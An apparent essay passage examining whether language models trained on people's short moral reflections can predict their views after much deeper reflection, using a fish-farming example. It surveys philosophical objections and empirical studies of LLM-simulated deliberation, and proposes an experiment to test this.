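Some arguments draw out the consequences of what Ruth already believes, much as a long proof does. Others make one consideration seem more important than it did before. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Beforehand he might call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Ruth's equivalent could be a saga about a fishing village that leaves its readers thinking that concern for fish is sentimental. After reading it, she would disagree with her earlier self about whether it had taught her anything, and no fact about fish would settle the disagreement.

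One could distrust any persuasion that would have worked regardless of its content. If a gifted speaker could have convinced Ruth of anything, it means little that he convinced her that fish don't matter. Carlsmith finds this criterion inadequate. People grow attached to their home town wherever it happens to be, and few regard the attachment as manipulation. A book might also persuade people only because of its particular content and still be a kind of mind control.

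The order of the arguments may also matter. Two students who read the same hints to a maths problem in different orders should get the same answer, and if they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake. Suppose Ruth begins her month with research on fish pain. She may conclude that ending a cruel practice justifies the loss of the farmers' livelihoods. If she spends her first weeks with farming families instead, she may later read the same research as a reason to improve the farms. The material is the same either way, and she need not have reasoned badly. This is path dependence, where the conclusion depends on the route taken as well as the material covered. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and ends up living with her in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith suspects that even idealized reflection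 could be just as contingent.

Some order effects would fade. If Ruth is swayed by whatever she read last, going through everything several times might settle her view, and her early wavering would be like careless slips in an exam. Other effects would grow, because an early conclusion influences what she reads next and whom she trusts. In that case, more years would make the difference between the two routes permanent.

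### Other people

Friends and opponents can correct Ruth's facts and point out gaps in her reasoning, much as a study group can help with a hard exam question. But they also influence her in ways unrelated to whether they are right. She may turn against fish farming because her daughter has, or soften towards it because the farmer she visits is kind and funny.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels strongly about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. If Ruth would reject her daughter's influence in the same way, removing it corrects an error by her own standard. But Ruth might say that learning from the people one loves is part of becoming a decent person, in which case her considered verdict depends on who her daughter is.

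Some proposals for very deep reflection replace family and friends with an institution. Many copies of Ruth could argue, bet and vote, or representatives of different moral views could bargain in a "moral parliament". Carlsmith notes that advocates of such schemes rarely describe the rules in any detail, although the rules can determine the result. Suppose that 40% of Ruth's copies want to ban fish farms, 35% want to reform them and 25% want to leave them alone. If the most popular option wins, the verdict is a ban. If the copies instead compare the options in pairs, and everyone who doesn't favor reform ranks it second, reform beats a ban by 60% to 40% and beats leaving the farms alone by 75% to 25%. The copies hold the same views in both cases, so someone has to choose a voting rule before Ruth can have a verdict.

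### When Ruth herself changes

Suppose Ruth looks after a tank of salmon for a year, comes to love them, and now finds it obvious that killing them is wrong. She may have noticed something about salmon that she had missed, or she may have become attached, as she would have to almost anything she fed every morning. Carlsmith raises the same problem about machines that produce bliss. People who use them regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, and it is unclear whether they have discovered something or become addicted. Changes like these alter what Ruth cares about when she judges an answer, so her earlier self may not accept her later verdict as a correction.

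Ruth's concepts may change too. If she learned enough about fish brains, she might find that "pain" covers several processes, only some of which occur in salmon. Her question about whether fish feel pain would then no longer have a yes-or-no answer. The comparison with exams can sometimes still hold when concepts change. A child who knows only positive numbers thinks nobody can take five from three, and later learns that the answer is minus two. She can check that the new numbers still give the right results for the sums she could already do. But Ruth can check a new concept of suffering only against her earlier moral judgments, and the new concept may give her reason to abandon those judgments.

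Learning a few more facts fits the comparison well, but learning a vast number leads to the same problem. No human could hold all the information about fish minds and every way of feeding people, and a mind that could would be very unlike Ruth's. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says the result is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and cannot explain further. He also warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree with him after going through the same transformation, but he would do so whether it had revealed something precious or simply turned him into an alien.

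He also makes the point with animals. Someone deciding whether to put down a dog would hardly consult a godlike being that had developed from the dog. Similarly, few people would take what a salmon would want if it had full information to be the salmon's own view.

### An adviser who knows everything

Philosophers ran into these difficulties while debating ideal-adviser theories and similar views, which are also known as full-information accounts of a person's good. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows when applied to Ruth:

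1. A standard for what is good for Ruth must judge all the lives open to her without error.
2. Some experiences contain information that nobody can get second-hand. A description of thirty years on a salmon farm would not tell Ruth what it is like to live them.
3. A fully informed Ruth would therefore have to live each life herself.
4. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she changes the later ones. A farmer who remembers decades as an animal-rights campaigner does not have an ordinary farmer's experience.
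5. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each from the point of view she has while living it, and her judgments may contradict one another.

Gwern rejects the demand for error-free judgments because no moral theory could meet it. He imagines a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so any theory could give the wrong advice about such a bomb. Gwern also collects replies from other writers. Stephen Campbell argues in a 2006 thesis that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a judge need not live a life to assess it, since knowing the facts about it may be enough.

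Tupa's reply helps more with value prediction, because a language model has read many descriptions of lives without living any of them. Allowing for error helps less, because if Ruth the farmer and Ruth the campaigner disagree, knowing that either could be wrong doesn't show which of them is. A commenter on Gwern's outline suggested that when some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable, much as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If so, there would be no correct label for training a model to predict which life is better.

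Connie Rosati raised two further objections in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One assumes that what is good for Ruth must connect with something she cares about. To understand fully how fish farming affects everyone involved, an adviser needs empathy that Ruth may lack. That empathy may lead the adviser to care about things that don't matter to Ruth, and advice based on them would give her no reason to act. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

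Norlin replied that whether people care about what such an adviser would want for them is an empirical question. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposed counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Ruth wishes she were more compassionate, then what a compassionate adviser wants for her is connected to something she cares about. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, instead argued that what the adviser can reasonably want Ruth to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to her. This limit would exclude galaxy Joe's mirrors, but it would also make the target much shallower than one based on fifty years with full information.

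Rosati also objects that the adviser is incoherent. Choosing an ice cream flavor does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined obtuseness means cultivating some sensibilities or suppressing them. A normal person needs a particular character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer one.

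Norlin thought this showed that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also observed that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. For Ruth, that would mean replacing the all-knowing adviser with a human who has studied the question for fifty years. Most of the objections about alien minds would no longer apply, but the order in which she studied would still matter.

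### Choosing a procedure

Teachers can use a hard exam question to compare methods of working, since a good method gets the right answer more often. Reflection may not allow this comparison, because its result may determine which answer is right. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch explained the difference with a watch. People keep the battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch, and a flat battery would make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, whatever the watch showed would be correct, and there would be no such reason to charge the battery.

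On the view Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, values are like the time in the second case. Something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The word "because" means the attitudes create the value instead of detecting it, so nobody can choose the process by how accurately it detects value. Carlsmith finds problems with every other way of choosing one.

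Suppose first that the choice ignores Ruth's own attitudes. Full information doesn't determine how she should weigh the suffering of fish against the livelihoods of farmers, although it looks like a neutral requirement because it leaves her nothing more to learn from the world. Adding requirements, such as calmness or a vivid imagination, introduces value judgments that need their own justification.

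One could instead let Ruth pick the process she now favours. But she may be as torn about methods of reflection as she is about fish. She could also choose badly, for example by favouring a method that would lock in her present beliefs before she had learned much. And it is unclear why her views about method should override her views about fish. If her favoured method implied that cruelty to fish is fine, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

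The remaining option is the process that Ruth would choose if she were idealized, but this is circular until someone says how to idealize her. Requiring that the person who comes out of a process approve of it doesn't help much, because anyone who can brainwash Ruth into new values can probably also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

Deep reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years are good, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seem better. With an exam answer, further checking is pointless once the answer is right.

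A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed taking small steps, each approved at the step before, similar to the chain of trusted future selves that Christiano and colleagues sketched. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and the commenter accepted that even the simplest steps involve value judgments. The commenter expected the method to help mainly with the most urgent and obvious problems, and expected people to still face hard questions afterward about which kinds of idealization are best.

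### Predicting a spread of outcomes

Researchers may not need the perfect procedure to make a prediction. They could choose a specific procedure, such as a year in which Ruth reads forty texts in random order and talks to six people chosen by lottery. Even if no single verdict is the right result of that year, each possible verdict has some probability, and a model could predict, for example, a 70% chance that Ruth comes to oppose fish farming. Ruth will go through the year only once, so her verdict can't confirm that figure. But researchers could check whether about 70% of the people given roughly that chance came to oppose fish farming.

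The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows how this could work when early choices affect later ones. Suppose Ruth owns one book against fish farming and one in favour. Each month she picks a book from her shelf at random, reads it, and buys another that takes the same side. Over many years the share of critical books settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If many Ruths started with the same two books, more reading would make each one's share more stable but wouldn't bring their shares closer together.

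If seven of her first ten purchases are critical, she has eight critical books out of twelve, and the chance that critical books will make up the majority in the long run is about 89%. No predictor could do better with the information available at that point, because the rest depends on choices she hasn't made yet. Real reflection is much more complicated, but the urn shows that a model may be uncertain without lacking any ability.

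This complicates the comparison with exams. On a well-made exam, perfect accuracy is possible, so wrong answers reflect the model's limitations. But if the best possible accuracy on Ruth's verdict after some period of reflection is 89%, a model that gets such cases right 85% of the time is doing very well. Researchers could estimate the best possible accuracy for a month or a year of reflection by giving similar people the same material in different orders and measuring how far their verdicts diverge, but they would have to guess it for fifty years of reflection.

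Predicting a spread also leaves open which procedure to specify, and people disagree about that. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, respondents generally supported letting society settle policies by democracy, by debate between well-intentioned experts, or by thinking for a long time. Their support held even when the procedure reached the opposite of their own view on a polarizing topic. But it weakened when the researchers deliberately worded questions to undermine this result, for instance by having people with opposing moral or political beliefs make the decisions. So people might support a procedure for deciding about fish farms when it is described in general terms, but support it less once they learn who would run it.

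### What most procedures share

Another reply is to rely only on conclusions that nearly all reasonable procedures lead to. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can say that those pursuits would be a mistake for him. Most procedures might lead Ruth to conclude that it is wrong to let fish suffocate when stunning them costs almost nothing, but lead her to different conclusions about whether to farm fish at all. Yudkowsky's requirement that extrapolated wishes cohere applies a similar idea across people.

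This reply keeps much of the comparison with exams, because a verdict that survives every change of order and company can be treated like a right answer. The reply's usefulness depends on how many verdicts survive. In a 2025 forum discussion about shaping an AI system's desires, a commenter put a probability of 0.7 on most people ending up quite close to one another after something like a long reflection, reasoning that people share most of the innate reactions that make some things feel good or bad. The commenter's doubts were that people might take different paths, especially in deciding what the reflection should look like and how far to rely on those innate reactions, and that the reactions might differ more between people than we think.

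The same commenter guessed that after one day's reflection, the person they were addressing would make moral judgments closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 Anthropic model, than to those of most people. After a long reflection, the commenter expected most people to be closer to that person than the model was. If so, a model that matches Ruth's one-day verdicts better than her neighbours do could still be a worse guide than her neighbours to her verdict after fifty years. The 0.7 is one person's guess and isn't based on data. Another participant thought that people learn much more of their morality from culture than the argument from shared reactions allows, which would make convergence harder to assume.

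Agreement between a model's predictions is also weaker evidence than agreement between actual reflections. A model that has learned to predict whatever sounds wise may predict the verdict that people owe fish gratitude and restraint, whichever procedure its prompt describes. Its predictions would then agree because they all came from the same rule. To check whether a model can distinguish between procedures, researchers could first test it on short ones known to lead people to different verdicts.

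### If reflection tracks a truth

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can answer Enoch's challenge directly. If there is a fact about whether farming fish is wrong, good reflection is a way to find it, much as a charged watch is a way to find the time. When two orders of reading lead Ruth to incompatible verdicts, at least one is false. Her fifty years would then be much like a long exam question, because there would be a correct answer to find.

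Whether predicting Ruth's final view would reveal the right answer about fish depends on which kind of realism is true. Carlsmith distinguished two kinds in a reply to a comment on his essay. In the first, value is independent of people's attitudes, but their idealized attitudes always converge on it, so a correct prediction of Ruth's view would also be a correct answer about fish. In the second, idealized attitudes may miss the truth, so Ruth could reflect flawlessly for fifty years and still be wrong. Predicting her view and finding the truth would then be different tasks for a model, and training on her verdicts would supervise only the prediction.

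Carlsmith once found it attractive to rely on idealized reflection without settling this debate. If there is an independent truth and all idealized attitudes converge on it, reflection would find it. If they don't converge, reflection would still be a person's best attempt at finding it. If there is no independent truth, the result of reflection would be correct by definition. He has become more sceptical, partly because the advice to carry out one's idealization procedure depends on there being a well-defined procedure.

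Some people see signs of a moral truth in the models. In the online conversation *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models learned a "natural abstraction" of goodness and no longer merely mirror human values. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is. If he is right, a model might have learned something about farmed fish that Ruth would eventually discover. But a model that had absorbed the moral outlook of thoughtful writers, or the standards its developers trained into it, could give the same impression. Telling these explanations apart would require moral questions on which the truth differs from what thoughtful writers believe, and some way of knowing the truth.

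### From a month to fifty years

When Ruth reflects for a day instead of a minute, she mostly gains facts about farms and time to check her reasoning. In a month, she also meets new arguments and new people. Fifty years with full information would also change her character and concepts, perhaps beyond recognition. The comparison with task difficulty therefore gets weaker as reflection gets deeper, and it is weakest at depths where people can't check predictions. The exam experiments can't show how much such changes matter, because the standard for a correct answer was the same on easy and hard questions.

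A developer could keep deep reflection a harder version of the same task by making it deeper in only some respects. For example, a model could predict what Ruth would conclude, with her present concerns, if she had correct answers to every factual question she considers relevant. That may be extremely difficult, since scientists still disagree about what fish feel, but only in the way a hard exam question is. Giving Ruth more time also keeps the task the same if she uses it to find mistakes that she would recognize as mistakes. So does adding arguments and conversations, if her verdict doesn't depend on their order or the people involved. Researchers can test this over a month by varying both at random.

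A change in character or concepts usually does not qualify, unless the earlier Ruth could recognize the result as what she was aiming for. A model may still correctly predict what she would think after years of living with salmon, but that would be the opinion of someone she might become. As Carlsmith concludes about his own idealized selves, that person would be a possible adviser, and the actual Ruth would have to decide how far to listen to her.

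## How well reflective judgments have been predicted so far

Researchers have rarely collected the judgments people reach after a day or a month of reflection, which they would need to score predictions of those judgments. The most direct attempt, in 2018, compared judgments people made within seconds with ones they made within minutes. Since 2025, several teams have had language models predict people's later survey answers or simulate group discussions. Nobody appears to have trained a model on short reflection about values and tested it on longer reflection.

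### From seconds to minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict slow judgments mostly from fast ones, because slow judgments take a long time to collect. A student, for example, can say within 30 seconds whether a lecture looks useful, but may need hours to check its sources. The researchers gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people made rough calculations from general knowledge, called Fermi estimates, to judge claims such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether statements by American political figures were true, and could search the web. They gave every answer as a probability.

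People had 15 seconds to answer each Fermi question. They could then revise their answer until 75 seconds had passed, and again until 255 seconds. For the political statements, the limits were 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 8 minutes.

The team scored each algorithm by the average squared difference between its predictions and people's slow judgments. If the prediction is 60% and the person says 90%, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Always guessing 50% gave an average error of 0.138 on the Fermi questions. The best algorithm got this down to 0.098 when it could learn from all the slow judgments in the training data. The researchers then hid the slow judgments for 97% of the pairs of question and person, and the same algorithm's error rose to 0.114. The share of the gain that survived is

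(0.138 − 0.114) / (0.138 − 0.098) = 0.024 / 0.040 = 60%

This figure is calculated like SGR, but the baseline is a constant guess of 50% instead of the untrained model. For the political statements, it is 71%. On the Fermi questions, another algorithm did slightly worse when it had all the labels but kept 72% of its gain, so the figure depends somewhat on the method.

These results are weak evidence about deeper reflection, mainly because the fast and slow judgments barely differed. People who were unsure at first often became more confident, but people who started out confident seldom changed their answers. This may be partly because participants were revising answers they had already given and did not have to use the remaining time. If fast judgments are close to slow ones, an algorithm trained on the fast ones is learning from nearly correct labels. "Slow" also meant about four minutes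 on one task and eight on the other, enough time to check some arithmetic or a news report but not to rethink one's values.

Slow labels also remained for 3% of the pairs. These amounted to fewer than 200 Fermi judgments, but an algorithm could still learn from them how answers tend to change with time, whereas it would have no such labels for Ruth's fifty years.

The best algorithm fitted a trend over time to everyone's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. This was possible because the test questions also appeared in the training data, and the algorithm could not have handled a question that nobody had answered yet. The researchers had hoped to use differences between people, but could hardly tell those differences from noise.

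They also checked how much knowing the correct answers would help. Predicting that everyone would be fully confident of the truth gave an error of 0.216 on the Fermi questions, much worse than guessing 50%. Predicting people's average confidence in true statements and in false ones gave 0.111. Someone who knows the correct answers still has to predict how close people will get to them in four minutes. Similarly, a system with all the facts about fish might predict Ruth's judgment badly if its prediction depended on her learning them all in a month.

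Both tasks had factual answers. In a third task, which was closer to a value judgment, researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part for the team to use it.

### What deliberation does to opinions

Deliberative polls provide data on longer reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. Deliberative polls thus resemble Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but they involve less reflection and their results can be checked.

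*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarizes research showing that average opinions often shift substantially in these polls. Participants also learn more about the subject, and their views on complex policy questions can become less polarized. But a change in the average doesn't show which individuals changed their views, and a prediction about Ruth depends on that.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied individuals in two large online polls. The 2022 poll, on the governance of virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Each poll also had a control group that answered both surveys without receiving materials or joining a discussion, to measure how much opinions change when people simply answer again.

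The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how much deliberation reordered people's opinions. It is the share of participant pairs that kept their order between the two surveys minus the share that swapped. A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and 0 means that the first survey gave no information about the order in the second. In 2022, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls, which means that about 62% of pairs kept their order among those who deliberated and about 65% did among the controls. The figures for 2023 were 66% and 69%.

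Deliberation lowered τ on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022. But the controls' opinions were reshuffled almost as much, so most of the changes in individual answers would probably have happened without deliberation. A model given only the participants' answers before and after could easily treat these changes as the result of reflection. The answers may be unusually unstable here because few people have settled opinions about how companies should govern virtual worlds.

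After deliberation in 2022, people's answers became less spread out on 43 questions and more spread out on 28. Among the controls, the spread increased on only two questions, and by less than 1%. A model that always predicted more agreement after deliberation would have been wrong on about two fifths of the questions.

Goyal and colleagues also matched transcripts to opinions in a third poll, held in 2021 with people from 38 American colleges. They used a language model to rate each statement as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In rooms where statements averaged one point higher, opinions moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, they moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger in rooms where speakers backed up their positions with examples, but not in rooms where they raised more new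 ideas.

The organizers had assigned people to rooms at random, so this may be path dependence, though people may also have spoken in favour of proposals that the briefing materials had already persuaded them to support. Either way, Ruth's verdict after a discussion would be much easier to predict if we knew who else would be in the room.

Answers to moral questions are unstable too. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that researchers typically ask people for their moral judgments only once, which makes sense only if people would give the same answers later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated the same moral scenario in different sessions and found that people's preferences changed in different ways. Some people came to consider fewer factors. If Ruth stopped thinking about the farmers because she was tired of the question, her verdict would change without any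 deeper reflection, and a model trained on her later verdict would learn from a change caused by boredom.

### Predicting the same person later

A model that predicts Ruth's considered views should at least be able to predict her ordinary ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), using a long-running panel survey of Dutch households. They gave models each person's background and pre-2023 answers and had them predict that person's later answers.

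In the larger of two tasks, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of people's answers when given no information about them. It matched 50.7% when given 34 background facts, such as age and income, and 53.1% when given a summary of the person's past answers and the most relevant of those answers. Past answers therefore improved its accuracy by about five percentage points compared with giving it no information. The best result from any of the three models was 53.6%.

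The overall distribution of answers was easier to predict, especially for politics, values and religion. The models did worst on questions that divided people and on people with unusual patterns of answers. This is discouraging for value prediction, because a question like the one about farmed fish is interesting mainly when people reach different conclusions, and a model that predicts the common answer will be wrong about people who give a different one.

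Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes repeat answers to some of the questions. Agreement between the first and second answers averaged 81.7%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that digital twins, which are models given one person's past answers, reached 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency. It also describes twins based on interviews and surveys that reached 86% of people's own consistency on an American social survey.

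These percentages look much better than those from the Dutch panel, partly because partial credit makes the scoring more generous. The later answers in all these studies also came from ordinary surveys, so the twins were predicting what people would say if asked again, not what they would say after thinking harder.

### Simulating a real deliberative poll

Another approach is to simulate the process and see what people conclude, as Leike proposed. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated panels with a real one from a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, in which citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors.

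For each of six language models, the team created 498 agents based on real people who had answered the first survey. Each agent was a copy of the model playing a person of a given age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents gave an opinion, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side.

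| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

A majority of the real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, and overall support barely changed during the three-day session. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction. A prediction that support would stay at its initial 57.0% would have been off by 2.2 points, while the closest simulation was off by 10.1.

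When the researchers asked directly what the real panel had recommended, all six models gave the correct answer, which was to resume construction. The models could therefore recall the outcome, but having them play the citizens did not elicit it. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the real result.

The agents' discussions had little effect on their final opinions. When Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation, letting each agent see only its own statements, final support differed by at most 9 points. In another test, agents read an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% of them switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. But in every model, fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

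This problem was not apparent from the transcripts. In simulated debates on other Korean policy questions, two AI judges found that agents responded to one another more with each round. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures as groups in which many did. Someone who judged a simulation of Ruth's month by how thoughtful it sounded could miss the same problem.

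The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. Each agent had only five facts about the person it played, and the models ran with their reasoning modes off. The organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals, which could be accurate even if many predictions about individuals were wrong.

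### Training on real discussions

Jang and colleagues used models without further training, but Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, trained some on real discussions. They recruited Americans to discuss controversial claims, such as that euthanasia can be justified, in groups of four. Each person privately rated a claim on a six-point scale, exchanged messages with each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. The final dataset covers 2,788 people and 107 topics.

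The researchers then had models play the participants, starting from their real backgrounds, first ratings and reasons. Members of the simulated groups came to agree too quickly. Over the discussion, the standard deviation of private ratings within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among real participants and 0.34 among agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. After the model was fine-tuned on what real participants had written, the fall was 0.06.

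One participant began by calling mainstream news biased and owned by billionaires, and still thought so at the end. The untrained model predicted that this person would announce a change of mind and finish at the opposite end of the scale. The fine-tuned model's prediction was close to what the person said.

Training also helped on 32 new topics and with two other small models. This is some of the best evidence that value prediction can improve with data, because the models learned something about how people respond to disagreement that applied beyond the training topics. They still made errors in predicting individual changes of opinion, and did worse when continuing from their own simulated messages than from real ones. That matters for long reflection, where each simulated step depends on the one before. The training and test discussions were also equally short, at under half an hour per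 session, so the experiment did not test transfer to deeper reflection.

### Too much agreement on a puzzle

In Chuang and colleagues' discussions, there was no way to check whether a group had agreed on the right answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used a puzzle with a known correct answer, the Wason selection task. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get it wrong at first. Shao took records of 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle and replayed each discussion with language-model agents that started from the participants' initial answers.

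About a fifth of the real participants never spoke, which makes it hard to tell whether their groups agreed. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement. The simulated versions reached it 85.2% of the time with a model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

The reasoning mode had mostly solved the puzzle instead of simulating the people. Only 17.1% of its agents kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion, and 84% of the 100 groups agreed on the correct cards, compared with 11% of the human groups. Even when agents couldn't see one another's messages, 91% of groups ended with identical answers. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of groups now agreed on a wrong answer. The agents'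 agreement was therefore a poor guide to whether they were right and to what people would have concluded.

Shao also replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring. In contrast to the puzzle, the agents converged less than the students had and held more firmly to their assigned opinions. Shao treats this result as exploratory because the sample had only five groups and 20 people. It is a reason not to assume that the excess agreement on the puzzle carries over to ethics, but the sample is too small to establish how the agents err on ethical questions.

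If the direction of the error does depend on the task, researchers can't correct a simulation of Ruth by always reducing the amount of agreement it predicts. They would need to know how the simulation errs on questions like hers. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) observes that few studies of persuasion check this. It proposes asking people after every turn of a conversation how strongly they believe something, so that researchers can compare the whole course of a simulated change of mind with that of a real one.

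### Asking models about the next thirty years

All these studies could check their predictions against real people. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, looked much further ahead but had no such check. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, vote on policies for 100 invented Americans. As a "delegate", a model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how well each outcome would serve that person and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. In some versions, it made a separate estimate for each of six five-year periods.

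On policies that divide experts, giving more weight to the long term moved a model's votes towards the answer it gave when it wasn't representing anyone. One proposal was that people should eat less meat to help the environment. As delegates, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini predicted that 68% or 69% of voters would support it. As trustees focused on the long term, all three voted for it on behalf of every voter. Claude Sonnet's support rose from 54% to 82%.

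Long-term interests are not the same as what someone would endorse after reflection, and these models are now old. But we would expect this result from a model that falls back on its own moral view when a question goes beyond what it knows about a person. If such a model predicted that Ruth would give up salmon after fifty years, it might predict the same for everyone else. The trustees also moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts agree, such as vaccination, but the models' own view matched the experts' on those subjects, so success there can't show which of the two the models were following.

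### The missing experiment

None of this work measures how well training on shallow reflection prepares a model to predict deeper reflection. Researchers could measure this by adapting the test that treats hasty verdicts as weak labels for considered ones. Several thousand people would give each verdict as a number between 0 (fine) and 1 (wrong), first after ten minutes and again after a day or a month. Researchers would randomize the order of the reading and the choice of conversation partners. One model would be trained on each set of verdicts, and an untrained copy would serve as SGR's baseline. All three would predict the deeper verdicts of new people on new questions, and every prompt, in training and testing, would state how long the person had reflected.

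The score would be a version of SGR that uses errors instead of accuracies, so the subtractions run the other way round:

(Untrained error − Shallow error) / (Untrained error − Deep error)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average squared error is 0.20 for the untrained model, 0.15 for the model trained on ten-minute verdicts, and 0.13 for the model trained on verdicts given after a month. The ratio is then (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.20 − 0.13), or 71%. Changing the ten-minute model's error by only 0.01 would move the ratio by 14 points, so the test would need many people and questions.

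The existing studies suggest some precautions. A pilot should find questions on which people change their minds, or the experiment will repeat the problem that Evans and colleagues had. Some participants should skip the ten-minute verdict, in case giving an early answer makes people stick to it. A control group should answer twice without reflecting, as in Goyal and colleagues' polls. The researchers should also compare the models with the prediction that each person's verdict will stay the same. If that prediction had an error of 0.14 in the invented example, it would be more accurate than the shallow model, despite the model's ratio of 71%.

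Researchers would also need to know the lowest error a prediction could achieve. They could estimate this by asking people for their verdicts again a few days after the month ends, with no new material in between. Suppose each verdict equals a person's stable view plus a random error with variance σ². The squared difference between two verdicts from the same person then averages 2σ², while a perfect prediction of the stable view would have an average squared error of σ². The lowest achievable error is therefore half the average squared difference between the two verdicts.

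If that difference were 0.16, another invented figure, the lowest achievable error would be 0.08. A better model could then remove 0.12 of the untrained model's 0.20 error. Shallow training would have removed 0.05 of that 0.12, or 42%, and deep training 0.07, or 58%. A model with shallow training could thus get 71% of the benefit of deep training and still make more than half of the avoidable error.

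The estimate depends on the retest measuring only noise. If Ruth is in the same bad mood both times, her verdicts will agree too well and the limit will look lower than it is. If she keeps thinking about fish during those few days, the limit will look higher. The retest also doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from path dependence.

The same experiment could run at several depths, such as a day, a week, a month and perhaps a year, to see whether the ratio falls as reflection gets deeper. People who have already spent years on a question might extend the range a little. But calculating the ratio requires deep verdicts, some to train one of the models and others to score all three, so nobody could calculate it for fifty years of reflection with full information. If the ratio were 71% at a day, 66% at a week and 60% at a month, someone could extend the trend to fifty years, but no measurement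 could show whether the real ratio followed it.

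## When success on checked cases justifies trust beyond them

Suppose a developer runs that experiment and finds that a model predicts people's verdicts well at a day, a month and a year. The fourth premise is that this success is strong enough evidence to act on the model's predictions of their verdicts at fifty years. People who want AI systems to take over safety research rely on a similar inference, and they have spelled out what it assumes.

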